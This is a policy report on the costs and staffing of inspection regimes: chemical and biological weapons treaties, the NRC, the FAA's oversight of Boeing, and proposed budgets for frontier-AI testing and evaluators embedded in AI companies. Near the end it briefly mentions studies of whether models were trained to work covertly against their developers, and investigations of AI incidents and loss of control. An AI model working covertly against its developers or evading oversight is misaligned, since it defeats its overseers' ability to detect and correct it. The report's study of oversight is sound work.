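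The destruction of the stockpiles did not lead to more industry inspections. The OPCW made 241 a year from 2015 to 2019, but the pandemic cut the number to about 80 in 2020 and 2021, and it has only partly recovered. India (2025) argued that the 241 planned for 2027 should count as a return to normal, not an increase. The OPCW may not be able to complete even the 210 planned for 2026. In the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), delivered in March, its head at the time blamed this on worsening security, rising travel costs and restrictions in several member states.

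Late payment of dues can leave the OPCW short of cash in a year for which it reports a surplus. In 2025 it had to take €3.0 million from its cash reserve because dues arrived late. Dues that arrive after the year's work is over appear in the accounts as a surplus, which was the main reason for the €6.9 million surplus for 2022. The shortfall that Deutsch reported in November 2026 was a quarter of the annual budget. That would be about €21 million, more than twice the €8 million to €9 million that members want to keep in the reserve.

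### Syria's declared weapons

In Syria, the convention's members showed how quickly they could pay for a new task. On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, on the edge of Damascus, and killed more than 1,400 people by some counts. The United States threatened airstrikes, and Syria agreed to join the convention. On 27 September, the OPCW's executive council approved a plan to destroy Syria's weapons, and inspectors reached Damascus four days later.

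The OPCW and the United Nations then set up a joint mission of about 100 people. Syria declared some 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and had disabled its declared production equipment by the end of October. Moving the chemicals through a civil war took longer, and the last of them left the country on 23 June 2014, more than four months after the target date. An American ship neutralised about 600 tonnes at sea that summer, and commercial plants finished destroying the rest in January 2016.

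Donors paid about €50 million into the OPCW's trust fund for destroying Syria's chemical weapons, equal to roughly 70 per cent of its regular budget for 2013. The full cost was higher, because the United Nations had its own fund and several governments lent ships. Donors gave quickly for much the same reasons as they did two years later for monitoring Iran's nuclear deal, and in Syria the likely alternative was military action.

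### Weapons Syria did not declare

From 2014, inspectors raised 26 problems with Syria's declaration, and by the end of 2024 they had resolved only seven. Under their questioning, Syria amended the declaration 20 times, adding a production plant, four research sites and six chemical agents. Syria also denied OPCW investigators access to sites where they were trying to establish who had used chemical weapons.

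Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, and the new authorities let inspectors in. By July 2025 the OPCW (2025) had "no doubt" that the old government had continuously tried to mislead it. In May 2026 inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, according to the Associated Press' *Watchdog says dozens of Assad-era chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). UN News' *Syria* reported that some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta. Syria had declared weapons at 26 locations in 2013, but the OPCW suspects that about 100 more locations were involved in the programme.

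In August 2026, Syria destroyed 42 aerial bombs under inspection, the first such destruction there since 2014, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026). Inspectors identified more suspected equipment in early November, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. The OPCW's 157th progress report on Syria, dated 26 October, appears in CBW Events' *OPCW institutional documents*. OPCW members first expected the work in Syria to take less than a year, but it has lasted 13 years.

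Even with a larger budget, inspectors probably would not have found these weapons while Assad was in power, because they could not freely search undeclared sites. But they still did useful work by correctly telling members for a decade that Syria's declaration was incomplete.

Funding matters more now that Syria has opened its sites. Inspectors visited 20 locations in the year to March 2026, and at that rate visiting 100 would take five years. Delay is also risky. The OPCW learned in August 2025 of 75 undeclared cylinders at a base near Aleppo but postponed its visit because the area was unsafe. When its team arrived in January, the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials said they had been removed on 24 December and reportedly taken to a scrapyard.

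The director-general called Syria the OPCW's most resource-intensive file, yet the new Syria fund received €438,498 for 2026. That would pay for about three people at the €150,000 per person assumed for the AI Office. The regular budget also funds some staff who work on Syria, but members decided to fund the mission mainly through voluntary contributions.

### Why the biological convention has no inspectors

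When states negotiated the biological convention around 1970, the Soviet Union opposed inspections on its territory, and many governments thought germs made poor weapons. The treaty therefore relies on members to report their own activities. They can also take complaints to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then built a vast secret weapons programme, which Russian president Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992.

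Members spent the 1990s trying to add verification to the Biological Weapons Convention. In 1993 government experts identified 21 measures that might help, and formal talks on a binding protocol began in 1995. By spring 2001 the chairman had a complete draft, with declarations, visits to declared sites, investigations of suspected violations and a permanent organisation to carry them out. In July the United States rejected the draft and the approach behind it. That December it proposed ending the negotiators' mandate, and the talks never resumed.

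The United States objected to the protocol on technical and commercial grounds. Inspectors of nuclear material can compare what enters a plant with what leaves it, but this method doesn't work for living organisms because they multiply. A bacterium that divides every 30 minutes can produce a billion descendants in 15 hours. A government can therefore keep a tiny sample, destroy everything else before an inspection, and regrow its stock afterwards. The same tanks can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon. American officials concluded that the protocol would catch few cheats and create false confidence that the others were complying.

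Supporters of verification reply that a weapons programme leaves evidence besides the germs themselves. In the 1990s, UN inspectors noticed that Iraq had imported far more of the nutrients used to grow bacteria than its hospitals could need. In 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents for weapons. Inspectors can therefore uncover a biological programme, but those in Iraq had powers that the Security Council imposed after a war. Routine visits under the protocol would have been much weaker.

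In a paper summarised by CBW Magazine (2025), Malcolm Dando and Simon Whitby argue that any future opportunity to strengthen the biological weapons convention should be used to add declarations, visits and inspections like those for chemicals, though they think such an opportunity is unlikely soon. The Syrian case gives their argument some support because it shows that inspectors can expose a false declaration even when they cannot find the weapons.

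The commercial objection was that inspectors might steal or leak trade secrets. A drug company's most valuable asset may be a strain of microbe, which someone could copy from a single swab. The American government also feared that inspectors might expose secrets from its own biodefence laboratories. The usual reply is "managed access", under which a company can cover equipment, restrict what inspectors see and refuse some samples, as long as it proves compliance in other ways. Chemical companies have accepted inspections for almost three decades. But a cheat can use the same protections to hide violations, which makes the technical objection harder to answer.

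### The talks in 2026

Members put verification back on the agenda in 2022, when they created a working group to strengthen the convention. The group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) is meant to go to the next review conference, in 2027. After the August session, delegates had formally or informally accepted 93.5 per cent of the text, according to Richard Guthrie's daily reports from Geneva, *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026).

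That percentage is a poor guide to the chance of success, because the group works by consensus. One government can block the whole report, and every agreed paragraph lapses if the rest fails. Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions, and in August the United States questioned wording about "legally-binding" verification. The last session is due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement the process "risks imploding".

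On verification, the draft would mainly set up another working group to discuss what to verify and whether the arrangements should be binding, so even if members agreed to it, they would not be creating an inspectorate. The draft would also establish one body to advise on science and another to help poorer members use biology for peaceful purposes. Delegates first discussed paying for that help from compulsory dues but moved to voluntary contributions to seek consensus. They also agreed that members could replace advisers at informal meetings, to save the cost of a formal one.

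Such savings are understandable, because the convention has struggled to pay for its existing work. Unpaid dues put its meetings and the support unit's contracts at risk in 2017 and 2018, so members created a small reserve funded by voluntary contributions. UNODA's *Latest Information* lists regular notices of what members have paid. Larger arrears would endanger the four-person unit, since losing one post would remove a quarter of its staff.

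### Mandate and danger

The anthrax attacks of 2001 are the clearest case of alarm failing to produce inspectors. Letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States that October and November, after the American government had rejected the protocol but before the talks ended. The United States later set aside $5.6 billion over ten years to buy vaccines and drugs against such attacks, but the Biological Weapons Convention got no inspectors. When its members created a support unit five years after the attacks, they gave it three posts and the job of organising meetings and collecting reports.

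In August 2026 the working group's chairman gave another warning, citing reports that researchers had used AI to design viruses not seen in nature. The support unit still has four posts. The OPCW has kept more than a hundred inspectors since the last declared stockpile was destroyed, because its members still have to open their chemical plants to inspection. In these two cases, staffing followed the mandate more closely than the scale of the stated danger.

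The comparison does not show that a mandate would have made the biological convention work. Guthrie points out that biological weapons have not spread as widely as many feared, and credits the convention with a major part in that. The mandates may also differ because the weapons differ. The chemical convention began with thousands of tonnes of munitions that inspectors could count.

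## Inspectors of nuclear plants and aircraft in the United States

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps at least two inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant in the United States and charges the industry for most of its budget. By contrast, most chemical plants open to international inspection go many years without a visit. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also watches a few powerful companies year-round, but it relies on the companies' own employees to do much of the checking.

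### What the NRC costs

The figures below come from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Congressional Budget Justification Fiscal Year 2027*.

| | Fiscal 2025, enacted | Fiscal 2026, enacted | Fiscal 2027, requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | $944.1 million | $971.5 million | $892.3 million |
| Due from fees | $807.0 million | $818.9 million | $756.2 million |
| Share due from fees | 85% | 84% | 85% |
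| All staff (FTEs) | 2,921 | 2,802 | 2,606 |
| Staff for oversight of operating reactors (FTEs) | 510 | 485 | 445 |

The NRC expects 95 power reactors to be operating in fiscal 2027. Its programme for operating reactors had 1,380 full-time-equivalent staff and $411.6 million in fiscal 2026, or about 15 people and $4.3 million per reactor. This spending per reactor is roughly 30 times what the IAEA spends from dues on an average site, but the NRC programme covers more work, including licensing, research, training and 29 smaller facilities.

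By law, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) must recover its whole budget through user fees, which are charges on the industry it regulates. The law exempts certain activities, such as international work and preparing rules for new types of reactor. The NRC's *Fee Schedules* (2026) sets out two kinds of fee for fiscal 2026. Companies pay $188.2 million for work on their own applications and inspections, billed mostly by the hour, and $630.6 million in annual fees that cover the other costs the NRC must recover.

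The NRC calculates its hourly rate of $337 by adding up salaries, support and overheads, then dividing the total by the hours its staff spend directly on regulation. Each of them provides 1,481 such hours a year, after leave, training and administration, so one person costs about $499,000 a year with overheads included. That is twice the $250,000 assumed for the hypothetical testing office. Two resident inspectors therefore cost about $1 million a year per site.

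### Living next to the plant

The NRC first tried resident inspectors in 1974. An early GAO report, *Is It Working*, describes a trial in which two inspectors covered four sites between them. After a 1977 study, the commissioners approved the idea and began sending resident inspectors to 20 sites.

On 28 March 1979, equipment failures and operators' mistakes led to a partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The NRC then expanded its existing resident inspector programme to at least two inspectors at each plant. The accident also led to a separate enforcement office within the agency, according to *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has* (Nilsen, 2026).

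Federal rules give resident inspectors the same immediate access to a plant as its regular employees, and the company may not warn staff that an inspector is coming. Resident inspectors check that valves close, pumps work and electrical equipment can supply power in an emergency. They can also respond quickly when something goes wrong. Specialists from regional offices visit to inspect areas such as radiation protection and engineering.

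Since the programme began, the NRC has worried about capture, in which inspectors come to see the plant as its managers do. Resident inspectors usually live near the plant, but the NRC discourages them from joining social activities with plant employees and makes them disclose any earlier relationships. They can stay at one plant for no more than seven years, and they also inspect other sites. The drawback of the time limit is that an inspector who has learned a plant's weaknesses must eventually leave it. Evaluators embedded in AI companies would face the same problem.

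An NRC employee told Nilsen that inspectors "have found stuff the plants did not find", including some significant safety problems. The claim is credible, but the employee's agency was facing cuts.

### Fewer hours and fewer people

In 2024 Congress passed the ADVANCE Act with bipartisan support, telling the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to make licensing and inspection more efficient. In May 2025 Trump ordered a wider overhaul of the agency. In February 2026 the agency's staff proposed to cut routine inspections by 38 per cent. That figure included savings already made in 2025 and planned cuts to security inspections. The commissioners approved the new approach on 25 March 2026, and most of the changes were due to take effect on 1 July.

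*Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026) gives the previous requirement as 2,012 hours of direct inspection a year for a typical two-reactor site. A 38 per cent cut reduces this to about 1,250. The two resident inspectors stay and take over some work from regional inspectors, who will visit less. Total inspection effort can be much higher than the routine minimum. Calvert Cliffs, a two-reactor plant in Maryland, had roughly 4,500 hours in 2018, according to The Calvert Recorder's *Fewer nuke plant inspections considered*. That figure probably includes preparation and extra inspections.

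King argues for the cut on the grounds that plants have become safer while inspection hours have barely changed. Inspection hours had fallen by 7 per cent since 2000, while the yearly number of events that could have led towards a serious accident had fallen by about 60 per cent. Emergency shutdowns had roughly halved, despite a slight recent rise. The average yearly number of serious inspection findings was 70 per cent lower after 2015 than before.

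These are large improvements, and shutdowns are hard to hide or misjudge. But the improvements happened under nearly full inspection, so they can't show what would happen with a third less inspection. King concedes that nobody can calculate from the trends how many hours effective oversight needs. Minor findings are an even worse guide, because they reached a low in 2020, when the pandemic disrupted inspections, and rose again as inspectors returned. King therefore gives them less weight.

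NRC staff proposed cutting some inspections in June 2019, before the present administration's reforms. The loss of staff is more recent. In fiscal 2025, 335 people left the agency and 105 joined, and resignations rose from 30 to 127 in a year. In May 2026 Commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators that the NRC had lost 510 employees in 16 months and hired 59, according to FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism*. He said that many of those who left were senior experts.

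In its budget documents, the NRC projects 186 new employees for fiscal 2026. If Crowell's count is right, at least 127 of them would have had to join in the last five months of the year. The agency says it usually recruits well at entry level but struggles to keep people when they are most valuable to private companies. It lists resident inspectors among its critical needs.

Critics also worry about the agency's independence. Opening remarks at a hearing of the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee (2026) accused White House and Energy Department operatives of shaping the NRC's priorities. Allison Macfarlane, a former NRC chair, pointed Nilsen to the Fukushima disaster in Japan, which followed years of collusion between officials and the plant's operator. NRC chairman Ho Nieh told senators there would be no rubber-stamping.

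### Mock attacks

Nuclear plants must be able to repel an armed attack, and the NRC tests this with mock attacks. A team attacks the plant using the equipment and tactics that the plant has to withstand, with laser gear in place of live ammunition. The guards try to stop the team before it can disable equipment whose loss would probably damage the reactor core.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has led commando drills at nuclear plants since 1991, and after the attacks of 11 September Congress required them at every plant every three years, according to Oil & Gas 360's *US nuclear power regulator phases out agency-led commando drills at plants*. The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* covers 33 drills in 2025, including some at a fuel facility. The defence was effective in 30, marginal in one and ineffective in two.

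In April 2026 the NRC's commissioners decided to hand the exercises over to the plants' owners. According to *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2026), the NRC will observe a single exercise run by the plant's owner after the current three-year cycle. Before then, owners will get a larger part in designing the scenarios. Staff must present a plan for the transition by June 2028. Overall, the NRC's revised security inspections use about half the resources of the old ones.

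The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026) objects that the country is losing an independent test. A company that chooses its own mock attackers has a reason to avoid scenarios it would lose, although a plant's staff may know its weak points best, which is an argument for involving them. The NRC's commissioners told agency staff to increase oversight if security performance declines, but an easier exercise would make a decline harder to detect.

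### Boeing's employees and the FAA

Aviation regulators rely much more on the companies they regulate. To sell a new aircraft, a manufacturer must show the FAA that the design meets safety rules. It submits plans for how it will prove this for each part. The FAA decides which plans to review itself and which to delegate. For a delegated plan, employees of the manufacturer check the evidence and approve it on the FAA's behalf.

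The FAA once appointed and supervised these representatives individually. Since 2009, Boeing has run its own unit of representatives under a system called Organization Designation Authorization, so they have reported to Boeing's managers. Around the time of the 737 MAX crashes, the unit had about 1,500 people and the FAA office that oversaw it had roughly 45, or one for every 33 people in the unit.

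The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from one sensor. Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful late in development, and important FAA officials did not know. The FAA had also delegated more of the work to Boeing as the project went on, from 28 of the 87 certification plans at first to 79 by November 2016, according to a 2020 timeline by the Transportation Department's inspector general.

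Official inquiries disagreed about delegation. An international panel of aviation authorities, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, found in October 2019 that the FAA had too little awareness of MCAS. It recommended a review of whether the office overseeing Boeing had enough experienced engineers. An expert committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary defended delegation in January 2020 and recommended keeping it. That September, the Democratic majority on the House transportation committee blamed both Boeing's concealment and the FAA's weak oversight. It cited an internal Boeing survey from 2016 in which 39 per cent of the representatives who replied had perceived undue pressure.

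The inspector general had already warned in 2015 that the FAA lacked an effective staffing model for overseeing these company units. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the MCAS software. A larger FAA office might have noticed the change to MCAS, but it would not have prevented the deception.

In March 2019 the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told senators that ending delegation would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion a year. Congress kept delegation but changed its rules in December 2020. The FAA now must approve individual representatives at the largest manufacturers, and the law forbids managers to interfere with their work.

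Those reforms mostly concerned design, but the next failure was in production. On 5 January 2024 a panel called a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight, because workers had not refitted four bolts. Nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board concluded in 2025 that Boeing had failed to train, guide and oversee its workers adequately, and that ineffective FAA oversight had contributed.

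The FAA's head, Mike Whitaker, conceded in June 2024 that his agency had been too hands-off and had concentrated on auditing paperwork. The FAA began putting more inspectors on the factory floor, with a target of 55 at Boeing and its supplier Spirit AeroSystems, up from 24. It also capped Boeing's production of the 737 MAX at 38 a month. The cap needed few extra staff and gave Boeing a strong financial reason to fix its factories. In the autumn of 2025 the FAA raised the cap to 42 and let Boeing resume some of the final safety certifications of individual aircraft.

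### Do inspections change anything?

The best evidence on whether inspections improve safety comes from ordinary workplaces, where officials chose some of the sites to inspect by lottery. Safety trends at nuclear plants and Boeing's factories can't show whether they do, because regulators send more inspectors where they expect problems.

*Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces in dangerous industries that California had picked at random for inspection with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not picked. The inspected employers had 9.4 per cent fewer injuries and 26 per cent lower injury costs. The researchers found no harm to jobs, sales or the firms' survival.

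*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) also found, using random assignment in a federal programme, that an inspection reduced serious injuries by about 9 per cent over five years. It estimated that choosing sites better could have prevented about twice as many injuries.

More inspections do not always improve compliance much. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2018) reports an experiment that doubled the rate of pollution inspections at randomly selected factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Compliance rose only slightly, probably because the extra inspections went to random factories rather than to the worst polluters, which officials already knew how to find. Publicity can be a cheaper way to improve compliance. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) found that one press release about a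 workplace's violations improved compliance at other workplaces as much as 210 inspections would.

None of these studies can measure the effect on rare catastrophes. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 9.4 per cent reduction at the usual level of significance, a trial would need about this many accidents in each group:

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ (ln 0.906)² ≈ 1,600

The United States has had one partial meltdown at a commercial power plant since 1979. Even if researchers counted near misses and ten occurred each year, the trial would take more than 300 years.

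The causes also differ. An inspector can see a missing guard on a saw and order the owner to fit one. The fault in MCAS was in its design, which looked acceptable unless the reviewer understood how the software, the sensor and the pilots would interact. The California study supports the modest claim that visits by someone with authority make managers more careful. That care probably matters for door-plug bolts too, but the 9.4 per cent figure should not be used to estimate how much inspectors reduce the risk of a meltdown or a crash.

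### What user fees buy

Congress sets the NRC's budget first, and the NRC then calculates the fees needed to recover it. The fees are therefore less steady, and grow less with the industry, than the usual argument for user fees suggests. New reactors do not automatically bring more inspectors, and the fees do not keep the agency open when Congress fails to pass a budget. In 2025 a lapse in appropriations interrupted routine security inspections, which helped reduce the year's total from 180 to 162.

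Fees also give the companies that pay them a direct financial interest in a smaller regulator. The fiscal 2027 request would reduce the NRC's budget by $79.1 million, but $62.7 million of that, or 79 per cent, would be lower fees, and taxpayers would save only $16.5 million. Politicians can therefore present the cut as a benefit to industry. Senator Shelley Moore Capito praised the request in May for "lowering those regulatory costs paid by the industry", according to EIN Presswire's *Chairman Capito Asks NRC Commissioners About ADVANCE Act Implementation and Increased Efficiency*.

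When staff leave, an agency spreads much of the same overhead over fewer working hours. This is the main reason the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's hourly rate rose from $318 to $337 in fiscal 2026, even though the costs it covers fell by 3 per cent. Companies may then complain that they are paying more for a weaker agency.

Fees can also pressure reviewers to finish quickly. Trump's order calls for decisions on new reactors within 18 months and on licence renewals within 12, enforced by limits on fees, according to POWER's *NRC Launches Major Reorganization as Licensing Deadlines and Reform Workload Intensify* (2026). In August 2026 the NRC capped what it can charge for these reviews. If a difficult safety question takes a review past the cap, the agency can't bill the applicant for the extra hours. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which promotes advanced reactors, supports fee reform but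 doubts that the caps will make reviews more efficient.

Some evidence on the effects of deadlines comes from drug regulation. The Food and Drug Administration has charged drug companies fees since 1992 and promised faster decisions in return. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to be withdrawn for safety reasons. The agency disputed the paper's data, and withdrawals are rare, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

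The FAA avoids these problems because taxes on tickets and fuel pay for most of its budget, and it generally does not bill Boeing for certification. But Boeing pays the representatives who act for the FAA, so it still finances its own oversight. Boeing also controls their careers, which gives it more influence over them than a plant owner has over an NRC inspector.

Another experiment in Gujarat suggests how much that difference matters. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported readings just below the legal limit. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report a false pass, and the factories went on to cut their pollution.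 The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each contributed. But when the fee goes to the regulator, as with the NRC's charges or the EU's supervisory fee on large platforms, the government at least chooses the inspector.

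## What testing and regulating frontier developers would cost

There are only estimates of what it would cost to test and regulate frontier AI developers, whereas the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can calculate the cost of an inspector from decades of payrolls. The most detailed estimate comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, whose staff wrote it after Anthropic released Mythos Preview in April 2026. It puts CAISSI's annual budget at $26 million for a "limited" centre and $84 million for an "equipped" one.

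### The published figures

The limited centre would run basic tests on new American and foreign models and write baseline standards. The equipped centre, which would cost about as much as one F-35A fighter jet, would test more models more often, help direct intelligence collection on foreign AI projects, and help set up a network through which banks and utilities report attacks that use AI.

Both budgets cover tasks that the administration's AI Action Plan recommended for the centre in July 2025. There are 17 of them, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISI*, and they include setting international standards but don't include enforcement. IFP therefore estimated the cost of the administration's plan, which may differ from the cost of adequate oversight. It consulted members of leading evaluation organisations and compared its figures with British staffing. IFP also campaigns for more funding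 and signed the April letter that ARI sent to House appropriators.

Representative Jay Obernolte's figure of nearly $100 million a year, which he gave without a cost breakdown, is close to the larger budget. He may have known of the think tank's estimate, so his figure is weak confirmation of it.

IFP says the United States would spend far more, $850 million a year, if it gave its centre the same share of government spending as Britain does. That figure is hard to reproduce. Britain's public spending is roughly £1.35 trillion a year and US federal spending roughly $7 trillion, so the British institute's £66 million would scale up to about $340 million. IFP may have used a narrower measure of spending for Britain than for the United States. In any case, the comparison is a poor guide to cost, because testing a model does not cost more when a larger country does it.

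Pour Demain, cited by Christoph, recommends that the EU have at least 160 supervisors by 2030. At the €150,000 a person assumed earlier, 160 supervisors would cost €24 million a year, or about €28 million with IFP's allowances for contracts and computing.

Under the EU AI Act, the Office "shall be allocated adequate resources", but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so the promise does not bind the people who set the budget. The Commission had already offered 80 additional staff in December 2023, according to an opinion article in European Business Review, which criticizes the fact that they were spread across the Office's other tasks as well.

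### Rebuilding the $84 million

IFP starts with a salary of $195,200, the top step of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington in 2025. It multiplies this by 1.8 to cover benefits, buildings and other running costs, which gives about $350,000 a post. Dividing each part of its budget by that sum shows how many people it has in mind:

| Work | Cost | Posts at $350,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing AI experts into government | $3.5 million | 10 |
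| Developing tests and standards | $24.6 million | 70 |
| Monitoring AI and running tests | $13.7 million | 39 |
| Sharing findings and working with industry and other countries | $10.2 million | 29 |
| **Total** | **$52.0 million** | **149** |

The total differs from the sum of the posts by one because of rounding. IFP then adds one support post for every six to ten technical ones, and 10 per cent of the payroll for other overheads. It adds a further 10 per cent of that subtotal for contracts and grants, and 8 per cent of it for computing.

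| Step | One support post per ten | One support post per six |
|---|---|---|
| Technical and policy staff | $52.0 million | $52.0 million |
| Support staff | $5.2 million | $8.7 million |
| Overheads | $5.7 million | $6.1 million |
| Contracts and grants | $6.3 million | $6.7 million |
| Computing | $5.0 million | $5.3 million |
| **Total** | **$74 million** | **$79 million** |

The parts therefore fall $5 million to $10 million short of $84 million. Reaching the full sum would take one support post for about every four technical ones. The think tank also mentions leaders and briefing staff, so it may have added some of them separately. The extra 10 per cent may also overstate the cost by counting again some running costs that the $350,000 already includes.

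Neither problem matters much compared with the uncertainty about pay and computing. The higher total is about $530,000 per technical post with everything included, close to the $499,000 that an NRC employee costs. The higher total would pay for about 173 people, not many more than the 160 that Pour Demain wants for the EU. Cost per person accounts for most of the difference in cost between those two proposals.

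### Paying more for staff

The $84 million centre would cost as much as the stock awards of 56 average OpenAI employees. OpenAI's stock-based pay averages $1.5 million per employee, according to Fore (2026), in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*. The Decoder's *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee* gives a workforce of roughly 4,000, which implies a total of about $6 billion a year.

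Anthropic recorded $2.2 billion of stock-based pay in the first half of 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*. It had 5,300 employees on 30 September, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. Dividing the expense by that headcount gives about $415,000 per employee for six months, or $830,000 a year. The true average was probably higher, because the company was growing fast, so it had fewer employees in the first half, and it had not yet recorded the cost of its restricted stock.

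These averages exaggerate what a testing office would have to offer, because they are accounting charges rather than cash and a few very large awards can raise them. But the pay gap is real for the specialists that governments want most. Centre for Future Generations' *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* estimates that a suitable scientific adviser for the AI Office could earn six or seven figures at a leading AI company.

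Two calculations show how much this matters. Adding $300,000 for each of the 149 technical posts brings pay to about $495,000 and raises the rebuilt total from $79 million to $123 million. Adding the full $1.5 million per post raises the total to $302 million. Both calculations keep support staff, contracts and overheads at their original dollar amounts, because paying engineers more does not increase those expenses.

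The British institute has recruited its technical staff without matching company pay, so the $302 million case is better treated as an upper limit than as a plan. Even the smaller increase would probably need a new law. IFP notes that NIST can already pay senior researchers above the ordinary scale, but those arrangements fall far short of $495,000.

The centre's careers page, which NIST updated on 30 September 2026, listed all six teams as not hiring, so pay was not the immediate obstacle to expansion that autumn. According to the page, the centre employs only US citizens, so higher salaries would not bring in the foreign specialists whom the British institute can employ. Most of the work must also be done in person, in Washington or San Francisco.

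### Paying more for computing

IFP's other weak assumption is that computing costs are a percentage of payroll. The cost of testing depends on how many models are released and how long each test takes, and the number of staff determines neither. The published budgets of CAISI and the British institute do not list computing separately, so any check of IFP's figure has to start from a hypothetical year of testing.

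Suppose the centre tests 30 models a year in five subjects, with 100 tasks in each subject and five attempts at each task. That makes 2,500 runs per model and 75,000 in all. The $5.3 million for computing would come to about $71 a run. This is ample for a chemistry question that a model answers in a minute, but could be far too little for an agent that spends hours trying to break into a simulated network.

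Testers have even less to spend on each run if they want to see the best a model can do. Results depend on the tools and instructions the model is given, and IFP says that testers must experiment to find the best setup. Trying four setups on every task would leave $18 a run. A budget ten times as large, $53 million, would allow $178 a run.

| Pay for technical staff | Computing as estimated | Ten times the computing |
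|---|---|---|
| Government pay | $79 million | $127 million |
| $300,000 more per post | $123 million | $171 million |
| $1.5 million more per post | $302 million | $350 million |

A reasonable estimate of the cost of the work in the Action Plan is $79 million to $171 million. Within that range, the higher pay and the extra computing add similar amounts.

Some of the computing may not appear in the centre's budget. OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-5.6 Sol for an outside evaluation in June, and Britain's institute uses public supercomputers. But a developer that supplies free computing can limit how many runs an evaluator makes.

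IFP also expects tests to last for many years once built, so that the 70 people who develop them can move on to other work. This looks optimistic, because by the spring of 2026 METR's set of software tasks was already unreliable for the strongest models. If tests keep becoming unreliable that fast, the centre will need those 70 people permanently to develop replacements.

### Evaluators inside the companies

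The Action Plan budget does not pay for evaluators who work inside the companies. In September, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving such evaluators access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started with access similar to an employee's. The team's six researchers have company laptops and office space, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report.

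METR can publish its findings even if Anthropic dislikes them. Anthropic may ask it to remove certain information, such as customer data and details of a model's architecture, but METR can say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

This differs greatly from ordinary outside testing. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve what METR published.

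On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that their access falls short of what Sam Altman promised in September. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months to examine whether training rewarded models for working covertly against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice if models did this.

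Apollo can report unfavourable findings, but it can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Apollo's access to employees may also be fragile. In October OpenAI fired three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a repost of a CNBC article. OpenAI disputed their account.

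Apollo's project took six people four months, or two FTEs, which would cost about $700,000 at the government rate of $350,000 per FTE. A permanent team of six would cost $2.1 million, or $3.2 million with support staff, overheads, contracts and computing. That is about three times the cost of the two resident inspectors at a nuclear plant. Paying each evaluator $300,000 more would raise the total to $5.0 million.

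Six companies signed the White House accord: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. A government team at each would cost $19 million a year at ordinary pay and $30 million at the higher rate. Rotating staff so that they don't grow too close to a company would add to the cost, since they would have to learn the systems at each new company.

### Investigators and enforcers

METR and the research group Redwood investigated the attack on Hugging Face, and METR then began looking into similar incidents at Anthropic. Its method includes reading transcripts, interviewing employees and studying the training that might have encouraged the behaviour, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* also proposes examining whether training might have suppressed signs of worse behaviour.

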